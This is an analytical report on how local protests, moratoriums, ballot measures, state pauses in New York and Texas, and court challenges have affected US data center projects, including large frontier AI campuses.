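Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The delay can result from a longer review, a lawsuit, a temporary denial, or opposition that makes the developer change its plans.

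The first report lists six blocked projects worth a total of $17.8 billion, of which $14 billion is a single proposal by the developer Tract near Phoenix, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the area that August. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the withdrawn one as blocked. The other five projects blocked nationwide over the two years total $3.8 billion.

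The delayed column is harder to interpret because the report counts each project's full value, whether the developer lost two months or might lose the whole project in court. More than half of the total is the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which had its rezoning but faced several lawsuits from opponents. The column also includes two projects that were approved within months. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission deferred a 300 MW campus in July 2024, and the county approved it 3–2 three months later. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission voted against a $750 million campus in July, and the city council approved it in September.

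Only the first report's free summary separates blocked projects from delayed ones. The summaries for 2025 and early 2026 give one figure for both, and several headlines then dropped the word "delayed". The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) both did so, although The Next Web's text has the full phrase. Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, did the same in September with the second-quarter figure. In the first report, blocked projects made up 28 percent of the total. If the share was the same in early 2026, which only the firm's paying customers can check, opponents blocked about $36 billion worth of projects in that quarter and delayed the rest.

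It is also unclear how much of this delay and cancellation local opposition caused. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew a proposed 250 MW data center after protests and petitions. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer blamed zoning ordinance changes that had pushed back construction. Both explanations may be true, since protests can lead officials to change an ordinance. But developers also drop projects because they can't get power, financing or a tenant, and public opposition gives them a respectable reason to withdraw. Data Center Watch's first report warns that attributing delays to opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", but people who cite the dollar figure rarely mention this caveat.

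The firm also reported that 20 of the 30 protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025, or 66 percent, were blocked or delayed. That figure probably overstates how often protesters win, because a database built from public sources is more likely to miss protests that attract no press and change nothing, and because the 20 include projects that later went ahead.

Data Center Watch has a commercial interest in people thinking that the political risk to data centers is large. It calls itself a consulting firm that helps clients evaluate political risks to large projects, and it sells its project-level data. Its *Q2 2025 Update* was priced at $2,500. It belongs to 10a Labs, which Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026) describes as an AI research and red-teaming firm (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The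 first report's list of cases looks careful, and this commercial interest is no reason to think the firm invents them, but it does make the list preferable to the total.

### Cancellations, capacity and planned spending

Heatmap Pro, a rival data service, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Data Center Watch found the same upward trend, but its number for 2025 is about twice as large. More than 20 further cancellations followed in early 2026, according to Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), a consultancy's study of 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn projects. Data Center Watch's figure for the first quarter was 75. The lists use different rules, so subtracting one from the other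 would be a mistake, but cancellations seem to make up between a quarter and a half of Data Center Watch's totals.

Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) made its own count in February 2026 and found four cancellations so far that year, plus four more projects that were unlikely to go ahead. Public opposition played a key role in each.

Heatmap's count also has the advantage of including electricity demand. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW), an average of about 190 megawatts each. That equals three or four campuses the size of New Carlisle once cooling and electrical losses are included, but it is less than 5 percent of the 106 GW that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects American data centers to need by 2035.

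A project's announced cost is a poor guide to its power capacity. Data Center Watch's first report gives both figures for two projects, and each works out to $10 million per megawatt. CyrusOne's project in Sangamon County, at $500 million for up to 634 MW, works out to less than $1 million per megawatt. Some developers announce the cost of a first building and others the cost of a full campus, with or without the chips. At $10 million per megawatt, the $130 billion from early 2026 would represent 13 GW, but it would represent far less if the announced sums include AI chips, which cost much more than the buildings that house them.

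Disrupted projects are usually compared with technology companies' planned spending. The largest American technology companies budgeted a record $725 billion for capital expenditure in 2026, most of it for data centers, according to Fortune (2026). The $130 billion in disrupted projects is 18 percent of that, but this percentage overstates the effect because the cost of a campus is spread over several years, while the budget covers a single year. Many of the disrupted projects also belonged to developers whose spending isn't included in the $725 billion.

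Many projects also run late for reasons other than local opposition, which limits how much a refusal can set them back. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, found 140 data centers with 16 GW of demand due for completion in 2026 and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. The firm blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as community opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW of the capacity promised for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, although a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build.

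### The largest AI sites

National totals include both campuses that could train a frontier model and much smaller buildings. Examining how opposition affected the largest known AI sites is a more direct test.

New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, the top three data centers in Epoch AI's November ranking, are all running. Microsoft is expanding its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to more than twice the size of any of them. Data Center Watch's first report covers the period when several of these four projects were getting started, and it lists none of them as blocked or delayed.

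In Memphis, Tennessee, groups including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national movement against data centers largely to that campaign. The campaign drew a great deal of attention, but xAI went on to build Colossus 2 in the same area.

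The best test of an outright refusal is the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, Michigan. After the project was rejected, the developers sued and got a settlement. Construction of the $16 billion campus began within weeks of the rejection, according to Fortune, so the refusal seems to have caused little delay.

A list of operating sites can't include one that a county refused, so the refused projects also need to be checked for any that might have become frontier facilities. In Data Center Watch's first report, no AI company or major cloud provider had publicly put its name to any of the six blocked proposals. At $10 million per megawatt, only Tract's would have been large enough to rank with today's leading facilities. The delayed projects include two that might have run frontier models. One is Amazon's $6 billion campus in King George County, Virginia, where a newly elected board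 reopened an agreement that its predecessors had approved. The other is a $12 billion proposal in Culpeper County that reports linked to Google or Meta.

Local opposition has delayed projects large enough for frontier AI and has sometimes made a large company renegotiate. The evidence includes no clear case of an AI company permanently losing a training campus it was relying on because of local opposition. Such a case could exist without outsiders knowing, since developers often hide the future tenant's name.

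### Peculiar, Missouri

Local opposition stopped a smaller project, the Harper Road Technology Park, a $1.5 billion data center that Diode Ventures proposed in the city of Peculiar in 2024. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar and objected to the look of the buildings, the noise and the effect on property values.

In August, the city's Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to its planning body. On October 3, the planning commission announced an ordinance that would take data centers out of the city's zoning code from October 17. Data Center Watch counts the project as blocked from that point. The dispute lasted about four months from the first organized resistance in June.

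Peculiar's change to its zoning code was a stronger barrier than refusing one application. The developers in Yorkville could come back with a design that used less water, but Diode could not win approval by revising its design, because the code no longer allowed any data center. Diode could only persuade the city to change the code again, sue, or leave. The city also avoided having to defend a judgment about Diode's particular plans.

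At the same rough price of $10 million per megawatt, the campus would have been about 150 MW, which is below frontier size. But a city that can remove data centers from its code can exclude a 1,000 MW campus as easily as a small one, if it acts before the developer has secured its approvals.

### More than 300 local pauses

Cities and counties have adopted pauses much faster than they have rejected individual projects. Local governments enacted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that by September the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 400 local measures in 17 states, including some not yet enacted. McGuireWoods' August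 figure of more than 100 local governments is much lower, probably because law firms and trackers disagree about whether to count proposals, renewals and expired pauses.

SemiAnalysis compared each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects. About 21 GW of planned capacity lay in places with a pause, but the firm expected only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, to be delayed. Local pauses accounted for about 1.5 GW and New York's statewide pause for the other 0.8 GW. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of American computing capacity in 2027 and says its forecast barely changed in a year. Buildings for 22 GW of that capacity are already under construction.

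A pause delays a project only if several things are true at once. It has to cover the parcel of land, be in force when the developer needs an approval, last long enough to matter, and apply in a way that the developer can't work around. Most pauses fail at least one of these conditions:

- In Brownsville, Texas, the city had removed the land for a planned SpaceX data center from its limits, so the city's moratorium didn't reach it.
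- Michigan has 45 enacted moratoriums, and SemiAnalysis found almost no planned capacity that they would affect.
- Pima County, Arizona, adopted a 120-day pause in September that left out Project Blue and Project Gravel, the two developments that residents had complained about. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026) also reports that Guilford County, North Carolina, scheduled a hearing on a pause when it had no data center applications to stop.

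A Pennsylvania township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for the special exception it needed, which pushed local approval into the following year. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

The SemiAnalysis audit is the best available evidence on pauses, but the firm was testing its own forecast and used AI agents for part of the research. The audit did not count a Texas state agency's pause on permits, which could affect more capacity than all the local measures together. It also covered only moratoriums, so it left out refused rezonings and developer withdrawals. Most of the blocked projects in Data Center Watch's first report ended in one of those two ways.

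It is also a poor measure of the effect on projects that nobody has proposed yet. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a growing number of places that act before any developer arrives. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, citing its limited water supply, adopted one that lasts through 2031. Trackers won't record a stopped project in either place because none was proposed, but a developer looking for land in 2028 will have to rule out Independence County. If hundreds of counties did this for years at a time, the effect on construction could be much larger than 2.3 GW, but most pauses so far are much shorter. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, and that officials mostly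 intended to use the time to write development standards.

Some places decide against a pause. Cheyenne, Wyoming, did so in May after a long public hearing, according to States Newsroom's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* (2026).

### The November ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other tallies from that week range from about 40 to 47 measures, and Ballotpedia's higher figures cover all of 2026. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a measure that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

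Some accounts made the results sound more drastic than they were. Capital B wrote that in all the other places voters either banned data centers or halted every planned facility. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a similar headline, but according to its text, at least six localities did so. Many of the measures were pauses of about 180 days, requirements for public approval, or limits on size.

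The limits on size matter most for frontier AI. The most common one was 25 MW, which amounts to a ban on frontier facilities, since New Carlisle is more than 40 times that size. National Law Review presents this limit to developers as targeted rather than categorical, which is fair for a company that wants to build a small data center.

Ohio had the most measures, and opponents of data centers won every vote. Wilmington voters rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centers on specific parcels, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Trenton adopted a 25 MW cap with 80 percent of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, nearly 77 percent approved a ban, which leaves the future of Smartland Energy's nearly $1 billion proposal unclear. WOWO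 reports that Smartland planned a 150 MW gas plant and hoped to sell the power to a data center next door, but did not plan to build the data center itself. This fits Schneier and Sanders' claim that opponents do best against speculative projects.

Existing projects are mostly safe from the new rules. State law often protects a developer's vested right to finish a project under the rules that applied when officials approved it. WVXU expects Ohio projects that are permitted or under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

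Voters can sometimes stop an approved project by replacing the officials who supported it. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 over their support for a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers and recalled three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, but the recall doesn't cancel Meta's approval.

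Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, is collecting signatures for a 2027 vote on a state constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centers above 25 MW. Developers have more than 200 projects planned or under construction in Ohio, so the amendment could affect far more capacity than any city charter.

### Public opinion

Polls suggest that refusals will continue. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose an AI data center near them, while 53 percent said they would oppose a nuclear power plant. By August, Heatmap found that 75 percent opposed data centers in their own communities. Pew Research Center found that 58 percent disliked politicians who supported building them nearby, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

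Fortune reports that only 8 percent of data center opponents live near one. This makes it harder for companies to win opponents over with quieter fans or better landscaping at existing sites, and it helps explain why counties with no proposed data centers are adopting pauses.

Whether data centers decide who wins elections is less clear. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. In September, Data Center Watch had written that there was limited evidence of the issue consistently determining results. The exit poll is newer, but voters who called the issue important may have voted the same way without it.

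*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by their position on data centers and found that posts against outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. That ratio is inflated because the labeling rules counted any post that reported a rejected project as opposition. The largest group of arguments against data centers, about 43 percent, concerned the use of resources such as water and power. Another 34 percent concerned secrecy and the way officials choose sites. None of the four main groups of arguments was about the danger of advanced AI. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, so these results may not reflect public opinion.

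## State-wide pauses and conditions in New York, Texas, Maine and Pennsylvania

SemiAnalysis estimates that New York's statewide pause will delay more than half as much capacity as all the country's active local pauses combined. Developers can't avoid state restrictions by moving to another county, and state agencies control permits and grid rules that a large project usually depends on wherever in the state it is built.

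Four states tried to use this power in 2026, in quite different ways.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | How it ends | Capacity held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 (July 14) | Discretionary state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Local permits, applications already complete, research and some other uses | When the state submits a final impact statement and findings | Nearly 12 GW of grid requests, of which about 0.8 GW is likely to be late |
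| New York, the legislature's bill (unsigned on December 2) | State permits for data centers of 20 MW or more | Projects already under construction, renewals of old permits, some research sites | Pause ends after a year, but many of the bill's other rules are permanent | None yet |
| Texas, grid pause (August 3) | The group study of new grid requests, and approvals to switch on sites of 75 MW or more | Sites with their own power or outside the main Texas grid | After an audit; no sign of an end by November 28 | Up to 194 GW of requests, mostly speculative |
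| Texas, permit pause (September 21) | State environmental permits for data centers | Permits already issued | Ended November 16 | Eight weeks' delay at most |
| Maine, LD 307 | New large data centers statewide | No exemption for a project in a former mill town | Vetoed in April | None |
| Pennsylvania, governor's standards | Developers who accept conditions in return for faster permits | Developers who decline | Not a pause | None |

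### New York's Executive Order 62

Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside certain permit applications for data centers that can draw 50 MW or more. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a law firm's note for developers, explains that the pause covers discretionary permits, which officials can grant or refuse on their own judgment. The applications wait until the Department of Public Service submits a generic environmental impact statement, which studies data centers as a class, including their effects on energy demand, water, air quality and noise.

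The order allows a project to proceed under the old rules if the department had declared its application complete before July 14. Otherwise, the project must wait, even if the developer has already started building. Projects that need only local zoning and building permits can also go ahead, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. A frontier campus would probably struggle to qualify for this exemption, since its generators are likely to need a state air permit.

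The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG lists quantum computing, biomedical research and the Empire AI consortium among the exempt research uses. Hochul launched Empire AI a couple of years ago to develop AI for the public good, and it has a large supercomputer in Buffalo, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Few data center rules depend on what the computers are for, as this one does. But the exemption doesn't take danger into account, so a research center is exempt however capable its models are, while a large commercial site that only stores photographs is not.

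New York's grid operator had 48 proposals from large electricity users at the end of 2025, totaling about 12 GW, up from six totaling about 1 GW in 2022, according to Facilities Dive. The 48 proposals average 250 MW, so some would be big enough for frontier AI if built, but they are only requests for electricity. Hochul spoke of 30 pending applications. The 0.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to be late is about 7 percent of the proposed 12 GW.

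New York was also not where the leading AI companies were building. AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) noted that the state had not been a destination for the largest sites. Some big projects had been proposed. In March, the town board of Portland, in western New York, gave "general approval" to the idea of a hyperscale data center (the industry's term for the largest kind) on a former golf course, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*. But none of the three largest operating AI sites is in New York, and the order seems to have deprived frontier developers of a possible location more than of a campus they were counting on.

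### When New York's pause will end

Hochul's office describes the pause as lasting up to a year, which would be until July 2027, but the order sets no fixed deadline. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits the final statement and its findings. The state's Public Service Commission issued a draft scope, which sets out what the study will cover, on September 17, as *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reported. Officials then held a technical conference on October 28. As of early December, they still had to produce the statement, take public comments and hold a hearing.

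Environmental groups want a broader study. In November, 24 of them told the commission that its draft focused on grid connections and neglected air, water, noise and household bills, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), which carries their press release. Less than two weeks later, Earthjustice, one of the groups, asked for a second conference on renewable power. It complained that speakers at the October conference had assumed data centers would run on fossil fuels until 2035–2040 (readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026)). The groups have good reasons for wanting a broader study, but it would probably take longer, and each extra month would extend the pause by a month.

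After the pause, New York seems more likely to impose conditions on data centers than to block them. In September, Hochul recommended that local governments ask developers for at least $1 million in community investment per megawatt, according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. At that rate, a campus the size of New Carlisle would owe its host about $1 billion. This is a tenth of the rough building cost of $10 million per megawatt, and a smaller share of the total once the developer has bought AI chips. The state is also considering a fund that would make data centers pay in advance for grid improvements and insure other customers against projects that never open. The companies building frontier facilities are among those best able to afford such terms.

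### The legislature's bill

On June 4, six weeks before the governor's order, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The briefing's title refers to the governor's order, not the bill.

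The choice between a 20 MW and a 50 MW threshold, which press coverage focused on, hardly matters for frontier AI because every frontier site is far above both. The bill's permanent rules would matter more. Data centers above 5 MW would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. BTPM NPR's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) puts the 2040 requirement at 90 percent and also lists special electricity and water rates, prevailing wages and American-made components. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) goes further, reporting that data centers would have to produce their own energy. These rules would be a much bigger obstacle than a year's wait for a developer that planned to open quickly by burning gas on site.

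The bill is weaker than the order in one respect, because it would exempt any project that had started construction by the date it took effect. BTPM NPR says the bill's research exemption covers only "public research", while DLA Piper says both the bill and the order exempt certain academic facilities and Empire AI. DLA Piper compared the two texts clause by clause, so its account is probably more reliable.

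Hochul had not signed the bill by December 2, when supporters rallied for it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) described it that day as still on its way to her desk. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Bill Conrad, an assemblyman who voted for it, expected her to negotiate amendments first.

In May, she said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium", but by October the moratorium was at the center of her reelection campaign. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. This is some evidence that the order burdens them little, but the group may also be making a tactical choice to support the milder measure because one of the two looks unavoidable.

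Hochul won in November. The New York Public Interest Research Group, which opposes large data centers, said her victory "proves" that New Yorkers largely oppose their expansion, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). The polls are better evidence than the election. In August, Siena University found that voters supported her pause by two to one, but in October only 2 percent of likely voters told Quinnipiac that data centers mattered most to their choice of governor.

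### Texas and its two pauses

Texas is a harder test because frontier developers were already building there. The Texas Tribune (2026) identified at least 335 operating data centers in the state and 248 planned ones. They include OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas. Each project had to disclose its tax breaks, power and water supply, effects on neighbors, and owners (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The state would deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. As in the local reviews, none of the required disclosures concerned the AI models a site would train or run.

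According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT that day stopped Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large new users as a group. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more final approval to start drawing power, which could leave a finished building waiting for electricity.

Abbott told ABC News that he had "pressed pause on any new data center" joining operations in Texas (Texas Standard). Lawyers at Gibson Dunn read his letter more narrowly, telling clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* that it "is not a moratorium on data center development". The pause didn't apply to sites that generate their own power, which don't need ERCOT's approval, or to places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso (TechSpot). Latitude Media expected the pause to push much development off the grid.

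The amount of capacity held up is very uncertain. In September, ERCOT sorted the requests in its queue and excluded 302 GW from Batch Zero. It conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66 GW in the top tier and another 158 totaling 128 GW in the next. The top tier alone is far more than the 38 GW of computing capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the whole country in 2027, so most of it was not about to open. If a project was years from needing power, a pause of four or five months may not change when its first chips run.

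Companies behind 93 percent of 465 projects responded to the audit, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story. Fewer than one company in ten had replied to the state's earlier request for details. The two requests may not be strictly comparable, but the threat of losing a grid connection seems to have led more companies to respond. This partly answers Depp's complaint that a freeze produces no information about which projects are serious. Within weeks, Abbott also announced that several big companies had promised to comply with his standards.

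On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT had finished its review. The order could have reached self-powered sites that the grid pause missed, since their gas turbines need air permits, but the agency enforced it unevenly. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) cites a report by two advocacy groups that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits. After the groups complained about permits that were still going through, the agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

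Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, more than three weeks before the audit's findings were due. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The terms of the New York governor's pause require a completed public study before it ends, while Abbott's office could end the Texas pause with a message to the agency.

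Texas had lifted only part of its freeze, although many headlines then reported that the freeze was over. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT's pause on grid approvals had ended. ERCOT was due to file its reports by December 10, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them on December 17. A developer with a new air permit may still be unable to connect to the grid.

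The grid pause does not seem to have delayed the state's best-known frontier project. Oracle said on September 10 that six of the eight buildings in Abilene had been delivered, which Epoch converts to 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the other two came online around November 1. Oracle hasn't confirmed that estimate, and Kern's article is a repost from an energy news site. But if Epoch is right, the campus grew by a third during the pause.

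The next pause could be stricter. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write tougher rules. She takes office on January 19. The legislature also convenes that month, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the utility commission to ask then for wider powers over data centers. Hinojosa would have to decide whether her moratorium covers sites with their own power. If she copies Abbott's grid pause, the developers in the greatest hurry can avoid it by generating their own power. A lasting halt to air permits would be much harder to avoid and would probably affect frontier AI more than anything New York has done.

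### Maine's veto

Maine nearly adopted a statewide pause before New York did. Its legislature passed one, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. According to AP, she vetoed it because it would have blocked a proposed data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

So one project in one town was enough to defeat a statewide pause. A statewide rule takes the decision away from places that want a data center as well as from those that don't, and a governor answers to both. In New York, Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, made the same objection and wanted local governments to strike their own deals with technology companies.

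The veto probably mattered little for frontier AI. AP doesn't link the Maine project to any AI company, and none of the three largest operating AI sites is in the state.

### Pennsylvania's faster permits

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has offered developers that the state will process their permits faster if they accept his standards for responsible development. Developers who decline can apply in the ordinary way and wait longer.

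Such an offer appeals most to developers who place a high value on the time saved. A company building a data center for ordinary cloud storage may not mind a few extra months, but a frontier developer racing its rivals minds a great deal, so frontier developers should be the most willing to accept conditions. Pennsylvania can therefore expect to influence how they build but not to slow them down, because developers that meet its standards get to open earlier. If the standards work as intended, Pennsylvania will be the only one of the four states whose policy brings frontier capacity online sooner.

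In 2025, the owner of the former Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania announced plans for a gas plant of up to 4.5 GW to power a data center campus on the site.

Developers in Pennsylvania still need local consent before they can get a state permit. A fast state review does little for a developer whose township refuses, so the standards may work best where neighbors already support the project.

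### States that may follow

By late October, at least 15 other states were considering a ban or pause, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of the governors and governors-elect who promised pauses during the campaign have yet to act, and no additional state appears to have put one into force between October and early December.

Illinois is closer to passing conditions than a pause. Its POWER Act would make data centers pay for the energy they use, report their water use, limit noise and diesel generators, and sign community benefit agreements. The roughly 1,000-page bill stalled in the spring, and lawmakers had not voted on it by November 18, though they could return to it in December, according to NPR Illinois' *‘Time is up’* (2026). The bill would have given Sangamon County's residents many of the protections they asked their board to wait for.

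Ohio could go further than any other state. The November measures were all local, but Conserve Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment would apply its 25 MW limit statewide. If the amendment qualifies for the 2027 ballot and passes, the ban won't expire when an agency finishes a study, and neither a new governor nor an ordinary law could remove it. Its immediate effect would depend heavily on whether it exempts projects that already have permits.

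## When courts and state legislatures strike down a refusal

Few refusals have the protection that a constitutional amendment would give Ohio's 25 MW limit. A county pause typically needs only the votes of a few commissioners, and a developer can ask a judge to void it or the state legislature to forbid it.

A court can strike down a refusal on about half a dozen grounds, and what the developer wins depends on the ground. Some end the refusal permanently, while others let the local government refuse again once it corrects its legal error. A claim for compensation may bring the developer money but no permit.

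### Power and procedure

The most basic objection is that the body that issued the refusal had no power to do so, which lawyers call *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). A judge looks for a state statute or constitutional provision that grants the power, expressly or by clear implication, and voids the refusal if there isn't one. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a lawyers' article for developers, applies the same reasoning to utilities. Towns that can't pause data centers themselves probably can't do it through a water authority they created. This argument could threaten halts on water service like the one in Ypsilanti.

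Minnesota law expressly lets cities adopt moratoriums, but a city can still be challenged for exceeding that power. In June 2026 a developer sued the city of Eagan, arguing that its moratorium regulated electricity demand, which is a matter for the state's utility commission.

A government body with the power to refuse a data center must also follow the correct procedure. Judges check whether officials gave proper notice, had a quorum and met in public. According to Legal 500, many courts also hold that a local government can't suspend an ordinance by a lesser act such as a resolution. Broad definitions can also make a moratorium vulnerable, and some define data centers so broadly that they cover the server room of a small business. A county can usually fix these defects by voting again, but developers may file applications in the meantime.

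Sometimes the dispute is over who may decide. In Taylor, Texas, residents collected more than 1,400 signatures to make the city council pause data centers or put the question on the ballot. KERA News' *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026) reported that the council did neither because it believed state law forbids zoning by popular vote. The residents then asked an appeals court to order a vote. Ohio's voters decided a similar question in November.

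A moratorium can also end without a court ruling. The county board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month moratorium in May, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid. Olsen (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium declared invalid* that the board could then vote as soon as August on a $5 billion data center proposed by Hut 8.

### Total bans and weak evidence

In some states, a local government may not completely exclude a lawful land use, such as a data center. Michigan's zoning law, for example, bars a community from completely prohibiting a land use if there is a demonstrated need for it there or in the surrounding area, unless the community has no suitable location for it. Legal 500 says a permanent ban would "almost certainly" fail. That seems too confident for the country as a whole, because state laws differ so much and courts have examined so few of these bans.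 A test may come in San Marcos, Texas, where the council voted 4–3 in June to make data centers ineligible anywhere in the city and some officials expect a lawsuit.

The 25 MW limits that many voters chose in November should be easier to defend than outright bans, because they allow small data centers. To overturn one, a developer would have to persuade a judge that a frontier campus is a separate land use, which the limit excludes completely.

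The evidence a local government needs depends on the kind of decision it makes. When a board rules on one company's permit, it acts somewhat like a court, and a judge will check whether substantial evidence in the record supports the decision. Neighbors' fears unsupported by facts are not enough. When the same board passes a general ordinance, it acts as a legislature, and a challenger must usually show that the decision was irrational, was unconstitutional or violated state procedures. So where state law allows both, a county may find it easier to defend a pause on every data center than the refusal of a single one.

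Emergency pauses are an exception. A California county that adopts one must show a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. Imperial County froze new data centers to give itself time to study them. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported in September that the court had struck down the freeze because the county had not produced enough evidence of such a threat. The county began drafting a new freeze.

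The project at the center of that dispute still couldn't go ahead. Two weeks earlier, Judge Brooks Anderholt had overturned the county's approval of the complex, which would cover nearly a million square feet and include gas generators and a giant battery system. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026) reported that the county had approved a merger of lots without first reviewing the environmental effects of the whole project. The approval, like the pause, therefore failed for lack of study. Opponents said county planners would have to start over.

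Judges also consider how long a pause lasts. Legal 500 finds that courts often accept about 12 months if officials use the time to write rules. By that standard, the moratoriums that run through 2028 in Harvey County, Kansas, and through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, are vulnerable to legal challenge. No court seems to have ruled on a pause in which a county didn't do the studies it had listed, but a judge could well treat such a pause as a ban.

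### Compensation and interstate commerce

A regulation can count as a taking that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment, even if the owner keeps the land. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Penn Central* (1978), when it upheld New York City's refusal to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. Courts consider three factors: how badly the regulation hurts the owner economically, how far it interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. None has a fixed weight, which makes results hard to predict.

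In 1992, the Court added a rule that, with narrow exceptions, a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking without any weighing of factors.

Landowners at Lake Tahoe tried to apply the automatic rule to a pause. A regional planning agency had imposed two moratoriums, which together stopped nearly all building on their land for 32 months while the agency drew up a plan. The owners argued that they had lost every use of the land for that period. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court disagreed 6–3, reasoning that a judge must consider the whole life of the property rather than treat the 32 months as a separate thing that the government took, and that land regains its value when a pause ends.

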